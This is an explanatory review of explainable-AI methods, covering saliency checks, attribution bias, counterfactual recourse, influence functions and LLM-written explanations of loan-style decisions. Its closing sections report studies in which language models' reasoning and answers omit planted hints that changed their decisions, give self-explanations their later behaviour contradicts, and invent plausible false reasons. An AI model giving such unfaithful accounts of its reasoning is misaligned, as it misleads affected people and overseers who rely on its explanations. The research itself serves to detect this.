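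In their own comparison on 1,000 photographs, they blurred the areas each map marked as most important and measured how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, although it had ranked below them under randomisation. They accept that blurring is flawed too, since it also creates unnatural images. They advise using randomisation as a yes/no check of whether the map responds at all.

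Passing the sanity checks is not strong evidence that a heatmap method is faithful. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two existing methods pass by comparing the gradients for all labels instead of using only the gradient for the chosen label. It also called for tests that disrupt the network less.

Researchers were still using the randomisation test in 2026, often with these objections in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticism and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and, as an additional check, shuffles the image's pixels.

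Results for the same method still conflict. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, as passing the test, and Grad-CAM as passing only partially. *FedXCrop* (2026) found nearly the opposite in a network that detects crop diseases. Randomising the final classifier left a correlation of 0.39 between the old and new Grad-CAM maps, and 0.75 between the old and new SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *FedXCrop* concludes that much of the SmoothGrad map reflects low-level structure in the image. But the maps could also have stayed similar because the early layers were still intact, and these numbers can't distinguish between the two explanations. Sarpong and Commey warn that a pass or a failure applies only to one implementation tested on one dataset, which seems the safest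 way to read any such result.

### Highlights in meaningless text

Word highlights have a different problem. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) exposed it in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training language models on texts with nothing to learn. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens with a random label. One dataset mixed the word "table", the word "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and a third put a set of different punctuation marks in random order. The researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model, and the newer ModernBERT ten times each, from different random starting points. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

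Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods and recorded which token each method ranked first in every test text. If neither the model nor the method had a preference, every position and every kind of token would come first equally often. They measured the departure from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The same distance showed how far each method differed from the other five, and how much the pattern varied among the ten training runs. These are the distances from an even spread for the texts made of full stops and commas:

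| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token, BERT | Token, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Plain gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the text. Integrated gradients highlighted tokens more evenly across the text but was biased towards full stops over commas. These biases varied with the type of text. In the texts made of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient on ModernBERT had almost no position bias (0.05) but a strong bias towards particular marks (0.56). ModernBERT generally showed less position bias than BERT and more bias towards particular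 tokens.

Some of this bias may faithfully reflect the model. A model that has learned nothing useful can still respond more to the first token than to the rest, and a good method should show that. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from an even spread reflects both the model's bias and the method's. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods. For position, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and dataset. Kamp and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the method that disagrees most with the others is less reliable. Disagreement would be a misleading sign if several methods shared the same fault.

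They then gave the models a task they could learn almost perfectly, detecting statements about cause and effect. Each text joined three sentences, of which either all described a cause or none did, and every set of three appeared in all six orders, so position should have made no difference overall. BERT's highlights still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. ModernBERT's were mostly more even. The biases were much smaller than in the meaningless texts, so the results from the meaningless texts show what the methods can do when there is no signal, not how far wrong they usually go. An official reading a highlighted complaint or asylum statement should be most wary of the colours when the text contains no obvious reason for the model's output.

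### Where is not why

A perfectly faithful heatmap would show which parts of an image the network's score was sensitive to. It would still leave out most of the explanation, because it would not show what the network treated those parts as or how it used them.

Suppose a safety inspector uses a network to sort photographs of building sites into "safe" and "dangerous". The network labels a photograph of a worker in a yellow cap as dangerous, and Grad-CAM puts a bright patch over his head. The inspector concludes that the network chose this label because the worker had no helmet. That could be right if one of the network's feature maps responds to heads without helmets and adds to the score for "dangerous".

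But the network may have mistaken the cap for a helmet. If most of the accident photographs in its training data showed people in helmets, it could have learned that helmets indicate danger. A feature map for helmets would then respond at the same spot and also add to the score. Grad-CAM would draw the same patch in both cases, so the inspector couldn't tell whether the network rated the scene dangerous because it detected no helmet or because it detected one. Showing the signs wouldn't help, because the head counts towards "dangerous" either way.

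The random-label experiment is a real example of the same gap. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that most of the methods produced very similar heatmaps of a handwritten 0 whether the network had learned to read digits or had memorised random labels. Both networks may have relied on the digit, as Yona and Greenfeld's argument allows, but they used it in entirely different ways.

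Text highlights have the same limit. If a model highlights "cheap" in a hotel review, the colour doesn't show whether it treated the word as "inexpensive" or "shoddy". Marking the highlight as positive or negative would narrow this down, since "inexpensive" is praise and "shoddy" is a complaint. In the building site example, the inspector would have to change the photograph to tell the two networks apart. If the same worker wore a proper helmet, the first network should classify the scene as safe, while the second would still classify it as dangerous.

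## What can examples and "what if" statements tell the person affected?

A refused applicant who reads that her debt-collection account has a weight of −40 still doesn't know what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to her application that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everyone who receives an automated decision, favourable or not. In their example, a lender turns down a man who earns £30,000 and tells him that it would have offered him the loan if he had earned £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, and argued that none of this requires the lender to explain how its model works internally.

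### Searching for the smallest change

Many different changes can flip a decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. If x is the applicant's data and x′ an altered version, their software solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered version, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance between the original and altered versions. The search starts from a random x′ and adjusts it to make the total smaller. It then raises λ, the weight on reaching the target score, and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

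Someone has to define the distance, because features come in different units. An extra £1,000 of income and one fewer credit card have no natural exchange rate. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies among people, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, so half the people in the data lie within this distance of the feature's median. Adding up absolute changes instead of their squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the statement short.

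"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The aim was to find what would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the answers included earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student can have. Race, recorded as 0 or 1, also took values such as 0.3 and −1.0 until the search was restricted to 0 and 1. With the MAD distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the exam scores moved to between 32.4 and 35.8. The statements for the two black students also included "and you were 'white'", which revealed that the network used race.

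The loan formula can produce the same kind of nonsense. If A and C could take any value between 0 and 1, the closest combination that scores 60 would be A = 0.44 and C = 0.69, but a debt record cannot be 69% clean. If each value must be yes or no, no single change gets the refused applicant to 60, but changing A and C together does. Her counterfactual therefore gives the combination that the SHAP weights left out: "You would have got the loan if your income had been above the cut-off and you had had no debt-collection account in the last 24 months."

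The smallest change may be one she cannot make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE, a program that looks for several different counterfactuals at once. It minimises

(average shortfall from approval) + λ₁ × (average distance from the applicant) − λ₂ × (diversity)

The shortfall is zero once a score is safely past the threshold, because pushing the score further would only require bigger changes. The diversity of two counterfactuals is 1 − s², where s = 1/(1 + the distance between them). If the two are identical, s = 1 and their diversity is zero.

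The lender approves only two kinds of applicant, (1,1,1) and (1,0,1). They differ in one feature out of three, so the distance is 1/3, s is 3/4 and the diversity is 7/16. DiCE might offer the refused applicant both. The second amounts to "raise your income, clear your debt record and use your card more", which is accurate but very bad advice. However, anyone who compares the two suggestions can see that card use makes no difference, which they could not tell from the first alone.

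### What the statement leaves open

A counterfactual guarantees that this model would approve an application with these exact values. The lender can check this by running the altered application through the model, which is why Mothilal and colleagues call counterfactuals always truthful about the model. The check is needed because a search method can suggest changes that don't work. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared eight search methods, including one that relied on a LIME surrogate. On wine-quality data, only 72.8% of that method's suggestions worked on the real model.

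Other changes may work just as well. On home-equity credit data from the scoring company FICO, the methods in that comparison nearly always found a valid counterfactual, but the average distance ranged from 0.36 to 1.37 across methods. A distance of 1 means that features moved by one MAD on average. An applicant who receives one of these suggestions cannot tell whether another method would have suggested a change only a quarter as large.

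The features that a counterfactual leaves unchanged are also easy to misread. Wachter and colleagues warn that if race stays the same, that is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the same network scored every student, but the statements for white students never mentioned race, so an auditor who read only those statements would have missed the discrimination.

The refused applicant also cannot tell from her letter whether she can safely use her card more. Her counterfactual leaves her card use low, and a lender that required all three features would have sent her an identical letter.

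### One set of values or a range

A single counterfactual gives even less information about features measured in numbers. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough may still not know whether £44,000 would have been. Some methods therefore give a range for each feature and guarantee approval for every combination of values within those ranges.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested whether ranges help people without technical training. They recruited 264 adults in the United States to play loan applicants and analysed the answers of the 252 who passed checks of attention and recall. A model judged the applications on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term. Each participant saw either single values or ranges, as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. For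 one application, the single-value version gave an income of $854 and the range version gave $412 to $1,013.

Participants then answered 12 questions about applications they had not seen before. In four, they chose which of three changes was most likely to get a refused application approved. In another four, they predicted whether a new application would succeed. In the other four, they chose which feature of an approved application would be most likely to cause a refusal if it changed.

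| Average result | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

The choice of table, sentences or number lines had no significant effect on understanding. It did affect speed. Participants took 6.0 minutes on average with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. Those who rated their own understanding higher tended to score higher, though self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

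Participants' comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they assumed that an application close to those values would probably succeed. That is often wrong, because the smallest change that flips a decision gives values right next to ones that are refused. People who saw ranges could check whether each value fell inside them.

Ranges were likely to have some advantage, because they contain more information than single values and are particularly well suited to questions about whether a new application would succeed. The participants also had no loan at stake. Still, a difference of almost four questions out of 12 is large, and it came from the explanations' content rather than their appearance. But a range can also be misunderstood. An applicant with an income of $1,200 falls outside the range above, so she is guaranteed neither approval nor rejection,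 and the lender may well approve her.

### Can she make the change?

The refused applicant can look for better-paid work, but she can't remove a debt-collection account from her past, so C will become true only with time, perhaps after almost two years. A counterfactual describes different data, which may not correspond to anything she can do.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) separates two questions a rejected borrower might ask: what led to the refusal, and how to improve his chances. An answer to the second is called recourse, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as the least costly action that changes the model's decision. One action, such as paying off a debt with a credit card, can change several features at once.

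Finding good recourse therefore requires knowledge of causes, which the model doesn't contain. DiCE partly makes up for this by discarding impossible suggestions afterwards, such as gaining a degree while getting younger. It also lets users set limits on a feature or list the features they can change. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use a causal model because an accurate one is hard to build and even harder to explain to the public. They add that a person doesn't need one to check her records for mistakes. She can treat each feature separately, because an error in one entry needn't affect the others. If the debt-collection account belongs to somebody else, the counterfactual shows her why it is worth disputing.

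Asking people about their limits seems to help. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites a study in which participants benefited more from ruling out changes or setting ranges than from ranking features by priority. It also cites a study in which people were more willing to accept a decision if the recommended change seemed reasonable to them. This calls for some caution, because a reasonable-sounding recommendation can make a bad decision easier to accept.

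### Will it still work after the model changes?

During the months or years that the applicant needs, the lender may retrain its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested how often counterfactuals survive this. They trained five networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for the unfavourable predictions, and then checked the same counterfactuals on 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions used new data or a different random starting point, others had a different architecture or slightly altered parameters. These are results for the credit data:

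| Method | Still valid after the change | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| Nearest favourable case on record | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| APΔS (tests small random changes to the parameters) | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE (tests candidates on 32 retrained models) | 97.8% | 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100.0% | 1.37 |

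Almost half the counterfactuals from the original search failed under the changed models, even though those models agreed with the old ones on most cases. On average across the four datasets, retraining on a random resample of the data changed 4.9% of predictions, and small parameter changes altered 1.0%. The smallest change that gets an applicant approved puts her just over the decision boundary, so even a slight shift in the boundary can reverse the decision. RobX moves her further, to where the model's score is stable. In its strict setting, the required change is about three times as large as in the original search.

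APΔS did much worse on another dataset than in the table, where it seems to offer the best trade-off. For breast cancer diagnoses, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid after the small parameter changes it is designed for, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. These failures did not violate its formal guarantee, which covers only small parameter changes. A lender that advertises "guaranteed" recourse should have to say which model changes the guarantee covers. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers another guarantee of this kind, for model changes up to a given size.

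The lender can also choose how robust a counterfactual must be. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains several models and lets the lender set how strongly they must agree on approval. The more agreement the lender requires, the further the counterfactual is from the applicant's present situation.

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that even robust counterfactuals steadily lose validity if a model keeps changing as new data arrive. It proposes repairing old counterfactuals as the model changes. This keeps the lender's records correct but does little for an applicant who has spent a year meeting the earlier conditions. The lender could protect her without any new mathematics by promising to honour those conditions for a fixed period.

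### Similar and typical past cases

The simplest example-based explanation shows an applicant the past cases most like hers. Three kinds of applicant differ from the refused applicant in only one respect: (1,1,0) with a score of 40, (0,0,0) with 20 and (0,1,1) with 50. The lender refused them all, so it would be true to tell her that similar applicants were refused, but this would not identify a reason. If she saw the three cases in full, she could work out that no single change would have got her approved, but not which two changes would have.

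The nearest *approved* applicant is more informative. Here that is (1,1,1), the same as her counterfactual. A real applicant's combination of values must be possible, whereas a search can invent an impossible one. But the nearest real case may be further from her than the counterfactual a search finds, as in the second row of the table above. Past cases can also mislead if an earlier model or a human loan officer decided them, because those decisions are not evidence of how the present model works.

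A prototype is a case chosen because it is typical of a group. Suppose the lender's typical refused applicant is (0,0,0) and its typical approved applicant is (1,1,1). They differ in all three features, so anyone comparing them would wrongly conclude that card use matters. Mothilal and colleagues mention MMD-critic, a method that selects both prototypes and "criticisms", which are cases the prototypes represent badly. An approved applicant with high card use, (1,0,1), would be a useful criticism here because it corrects that mistake.

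### Influential training cases

A model gets its rules from training data, so another kind of explanation identifies the training cases that contributed most to a decision. The direct way to measure a case's contribution is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the output changes. Repeating this for every case would take far too long with a large model, but influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

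The influence calculation gives every training case a weight of 1, works out how fast the output changes when the weight of one case drops slightly, and assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate until the weight reaches 0. For example, a very simple model might predict the same loss for every loan, £400, which is the average of five past losses of £100, £200, £300, £400 and £1,000. The influence calculation for the largest loss gives (1,000 − 400)/5 = £120, so without that loss the prediction should fall to £280. Retraining on the other four gives £250. With thousands of cases, the two answers would be almost the same.

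For a model with many parameters, the usual formula is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, z is the training case and z′ is the case to be explained. The two gradients ∇L describe how the error on each case changes with each parameter, and H describes the curvature of the average training error. A positive result means removing z would increase the error on z′, so z helped the model with that case. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with two billion parameters it would have four billion billion entries. Researchers therefore replace it with approximations such as K-FAC, which divides H into simplified blocks based on the network's layers.

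The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which seldom happens with neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence in a neural network measures how the trained model responds when a training sentence gets more weight, and does not directly predict the result of retraining without that sentence.

How well the estimates match retraining varies widely between methods. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the rate of change through the whole training process instead of approximating it with the formula above. They removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and repeated the fine-tuning each time. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while those of earlier methods were no better than guesses. For an image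 classifier, the correlation was 0.96 for their method and 0.25 for earlier ones.

That success has not carried over to longer training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied the same method to the full training run of a language model with 86 million parameters and found correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a somewhat larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. But the rankings of individual blocks of training data barely correlated between training runs (0.09 at most), although broader patterns among types of data recurred. Ilyas and Engstrom had held all the randomness of training fixed, such as the order of the data, so their estimates applied to one specific model.

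*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that, even in a small network, random differences between repeated training runs almost completely hid the effect of removing single cases from the training data. The effect became visible only in averages over many runs.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cases with high influence are at least relevant. They trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, and kept the facts that only the full model had learned. For "Paris is the capital of France", a supporting sentence would mention both Paris and France. Of the ten sentences ranked most influential for a fact, at most 35% mentioned both of its terms in one collection of texts, and at most 26% in Wikipedia. Many of the others mentioned only one term, and some of those may have helped,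 since removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy on such facts by less than four percentage points. For one point of grammar, the use of words like "himself", at most 30% of the sentences that influence methods found were relevant, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search.

A lender's scoring model may be much simpler than these. Ilyas and Engstrom note that influence estimates are nearly perfect for standard statistical models such as logistic regression. The estimates could help an auditor find a wrongly recorded default that lowered the refused applicant's score. They would be less useful if the model had learned to penalise debt-collection accounts because 500 borrowers with such accounts had defaulted. Removing any one of the 500 from the training data would change almost nothing, so each would have an influence close to zero, even though together they caused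 the penalty.

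## Does a written explanation report the model's real reasons?

The refused applicant gets a letter that reads, "We refused your application mainly because of a debt-collection account." Three procedures could have produced that sentence, and each connects it to the decision in a different way. A program may have inserted the feature with the largest weight into a standard sentence. A language model may have turned the table of weights into prose. Or the lender may have used a language model to judge the application, then prompted it to explain the decision.

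### A standard sentence with a blank

A program can fill in a template without a language model. It calculates the weights, sorts them by size and inserts a stock phrase for the top feature after "mainly because of". The wording therefore depends only on the weights and fixed rules. The explanation can still be wrong, because the weights depend on the choices described earlier, such as the reference case, and somebody may have attached the wrong phrase to a feature. Whoever wrote the template also decided how many features to mention and what "mainly because of" would mean.

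The sentence in the letter fits the applicant's weights of −30 for income, 0 for card use and −40 for debt collection. But "mainly" is true only of her score, since income and debt collection count equally in the decision itself. A template that prints only the top feature also leaves out the problem with her income. US lenders have to state the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Under the official commentary on this rule, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and include every principal reason. The letter meets the first condition and probably fails the second.

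The applicant is also likely to infer that she will get a loan once the account is gone, which isn't stated in the sentence. The lender would refuse her again if her income stayed the same.

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied this problem in rule systems, including the US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B cited only the assets when explaining the refusal. This explanation is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

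The paper says that an explanation has "recourse validity" if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. In the loan example, the low income and the debt-collection account are independent reasons, and either is enough for a refusal. An explanation has to cite something from each independent reason, so naming only one fails and naming both passes. Naming all three features also passes, even though card use made no difference. The paper therefore also reports the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason, here two out of three.

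Arunkumar V gave 20 language models the rules and the facts of each case and asked them to explain the refusals. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. Checking whether the reasons were true did not identify these failures. When several reasons applied, this check scored 0.49, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The leading commercial models did much better, with 92% to 99% of their explanations citing facts that could be changed to reverse the refusal. But when four or more independent reasons applied, six of the nine sets of results from these and other reasoning models fell below 80%.

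The cases were drawn evenly from the possible combinations of facts, not from real applications, so these percentages don't measure how often real letters mislead people. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped most of the weaker models. A lender could also use a template that lists every rule: "You need an income above the cut-off and 24 months without a debt-collection account, and you have neither."

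### When a language model writes up the weights

Most people find a list of weights hard to read, and letters written from a template sound stiff. Researchers have therefore begun to give the weights to a language model and ask it for a readable account, called an XAI narrative. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), five language models wrote these narratives for 400 people whom a scoring model had judged unfavourably. The cases came from four datasets on credit, employment and education. Each prompt contained the person's details, typical values for people who had been accepted, the predicted risk and cut-off, and the three largest SHAP values.

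The connection between words and weights is now only an instruction to a language model, which can copy a value wrongly, put the factors in the wrong order or reverse the direction of one. To count such errors, Van den Bulck and colleagues had another language model extract what each narrative claimed about every factor, then compared the claims with the prompt. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand, and 94 were entirely correct. These are the results for the 100 credit applicants:

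| Language model | Correct value | Correct direction | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The low rank scores exaggerate the errors, because swapping two factors counts as two mistakes. Applicants have more reason to care whether the letter gets the direction of each factor's effect right. With three factors in each letter, 98% accuracy on direction still means that up to six letters in a hundred could get one wrong. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

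Across all four datasets, when a narrative got a factor's direction wrong, 86% of the time it presented something that had counted *for* the person as a reason for the refusal. In the credit data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, as did a credit history labelled "critical". Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. The same error could occur with the invented lender's formula. When the refused applicant is compared with all eight kinds of applicant, her low card use gets +5, but a language model might well write that she "has made little use of credit, which gives the lender little evidence of reliability".

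Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Some come from a mismatch between the score and the decision. In the school data, a predicted 10% risk of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes, and for a third of the students, the top three factors all pointed towards passing. The correct explanation would have been that the cut-off was low. Two of the language models instead generated false descriptions of students' weaknesses, such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

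These errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the explanations gave the correct direction of the most important factor for only 37% of women, against 70% of men. Telling GPT-4o mini that a young employee was older made almost no difference, which suggests it was responding to experience and not age.

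### Reasons that the weights do not contain

A SHAP value shows only how much a factor counted, but a narrative usually adds a reason why it counted. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) told their language models to suggest briefly why each factor might have mattered. For a model that predicts football awards, for example, a narrative might say that fouls lowered a team's chances because people generally don't appreciate aggressive play. For the refused applicant, it might say that a debt-collection account "shows difficulty in managing repayments". The lender's formula only subtracts points for the account, and the explanation about managing repayments comes from the language model's general knowledge.

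An overall rate for such additions would not be useful, because the prompt asked for one addition per factor. Van den Bulck and colleagues do give a rate for one kind of addition that the prompt ruled out. GPT-4o mini was told in the prompt that the school model did not use students' health, but it still mentioned health for 27.9% of the students whose health was fair or worse. In nearly half of its mentions of health, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

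Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also tested weights that contradict common sense by reversing the direction of every factor in the table before giving it to the language models. In the reversed table, for instance, scoring five goals lowered a team's chance of the award. The language models were supposed to report the table as given, but between 15% and 31% of the directions in their narratives matched the original table instead. With the original table, they had got only about 1% to 4% of directions wrong. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to expose faulty models, because the language model is most likely to "correct" the weights when the scoring model has learned something absurd.

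A program can catch many of these errors before a letter goes out. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which 30 of 100 narratives contained at least one wrong value, direction or rank. In each round, a language model extracted the claims, a simple program compared them with the SHAP table, and the model revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and 3 after two. Adding a reviewer that asked for smoother prose made the order of the factors less accurate in four of the five datasets.

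This check covers only what the table contains. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect unreasonable additions by using a language model to measure how unlikely each sentence was. That worked on sentences they had altered by hand, but not reliably on the narratives written from reversed tables. He and Martens also found the measure uninformative and dropped it. A narrative can therefore pass every automatic check and still give the applicant a false story about why her account counted. Fluent text may also reassure people without helping them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that narratives raised readers' confidence but not their accuracy, though the readers in its experiments were language models.

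### Asking the model itself

Now suppose the lender has no formula and instead gives each application to a language model, which outputs "refuse" for one of them. If someone asks why, the model generates an explanation as it does any other text, by producing likely next words given the application, its earlier output and the question. No step in this process looks up the calculation that led to "refuse". The explanation may still be right, because the same network produced both texts. But the lender has no table of weights to check it against, and according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

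Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, isn't strictly a post-hoc explanation, because the written steps become part of the model's input and can affect the answer. Companies and officials may still read it as one. The steps can leave out things that influenced the answer, or lead up to an answer that the model would have given without them.

One way to check a model's explanation of its own answer is to compare it with a separate attribution. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares SHAP values for a language model's risk estimates on financial data with the factors listed in the model's own explanations. A mismatch is not conclusive, because SHAP values depend on choices about how to calculate them. Most researchers therefore use experiments in which they know what changed the answer.

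### Inserting a cue

In a cue-insertion test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint towards a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. For example, the lender could add a note to an application saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the application without the note and refuses it with the note, an explanation that mentions only the debt-collection account leaves out the note that changed the decision.

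*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave language models questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and added hints such as a supposed expert's suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of the answers. The hints changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike the models above, were trained specifically to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young's account, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail does not indicate that an explanation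 is complete. Rewarding models for correct answers improved these rates only modestly, and the improvement levelled off.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions, the same six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

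Deciding whether a text "acknowledges" a hint takes judgement. Young reports elsewhere that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss as a product of the classification method.

Another of Young's results matters more to the refused applicant, who would normally get a model's answer but not its working notes. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the answers, so the answers are less informative whatever the cause. Young interprets the gap as models recognising the hint's influence and suppressing it, but a keyword search cannot establish that. The notes might mention a hint without saying that it decided anything, and a short answer leaves out a great deal.

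This kind of test checks only for the influence that researchers planted, so an explanation may pass and still omit all the others. Results with one hint may also not apply to another, even for the same model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### Changing the input or the reasoning

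An explanation also implies what the model would do in other cases, and researchers can test that by editing the input. If the explanation from the lender's language model is that the applicant was refused because of her debt-collection account, researchers can delete the account from the application and run the model again.

In a stricter version, the model has to propose the smallest edit that would change its own answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) judges such edits unreliable. It explains that the edited case has to go to the model in a new conversation, because the earlier answer would otherwise still be in view and might influence the new one. Replacing the whole application with a wealthy person's would probably bring approval but explain nothing, so *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures how close the edit is to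 the original as well as whether it changes the answer. It also measures whether the edit changes the words that people marked as relevant, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

Other researchers ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that self-explanations help, but about 7% of those from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing the deaths of four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and gave the reasonable-sounding explanation that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to act, contrary to that explanation.

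*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found a benefit, both for human participants and for language models acting as predictors. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. For example, a self-explanation that mentions only the debt-collection account might look excellent if every test changes the account, but poor if some tests change the income.

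Written reasoning allows a more direct experiment, because researchers can alter the steps and let the model continue from there. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes and rephrased steps in Claude models. If the lender's model had written "the applicant has a recent debt-collection account", an auditor could change this to "no debt-collection account" and see whether the answer becomes "approve". If it does, the sentence mattered, though others may have too; otherwise, the model was not relying on it. Lanham and colleagues found that the written steps influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

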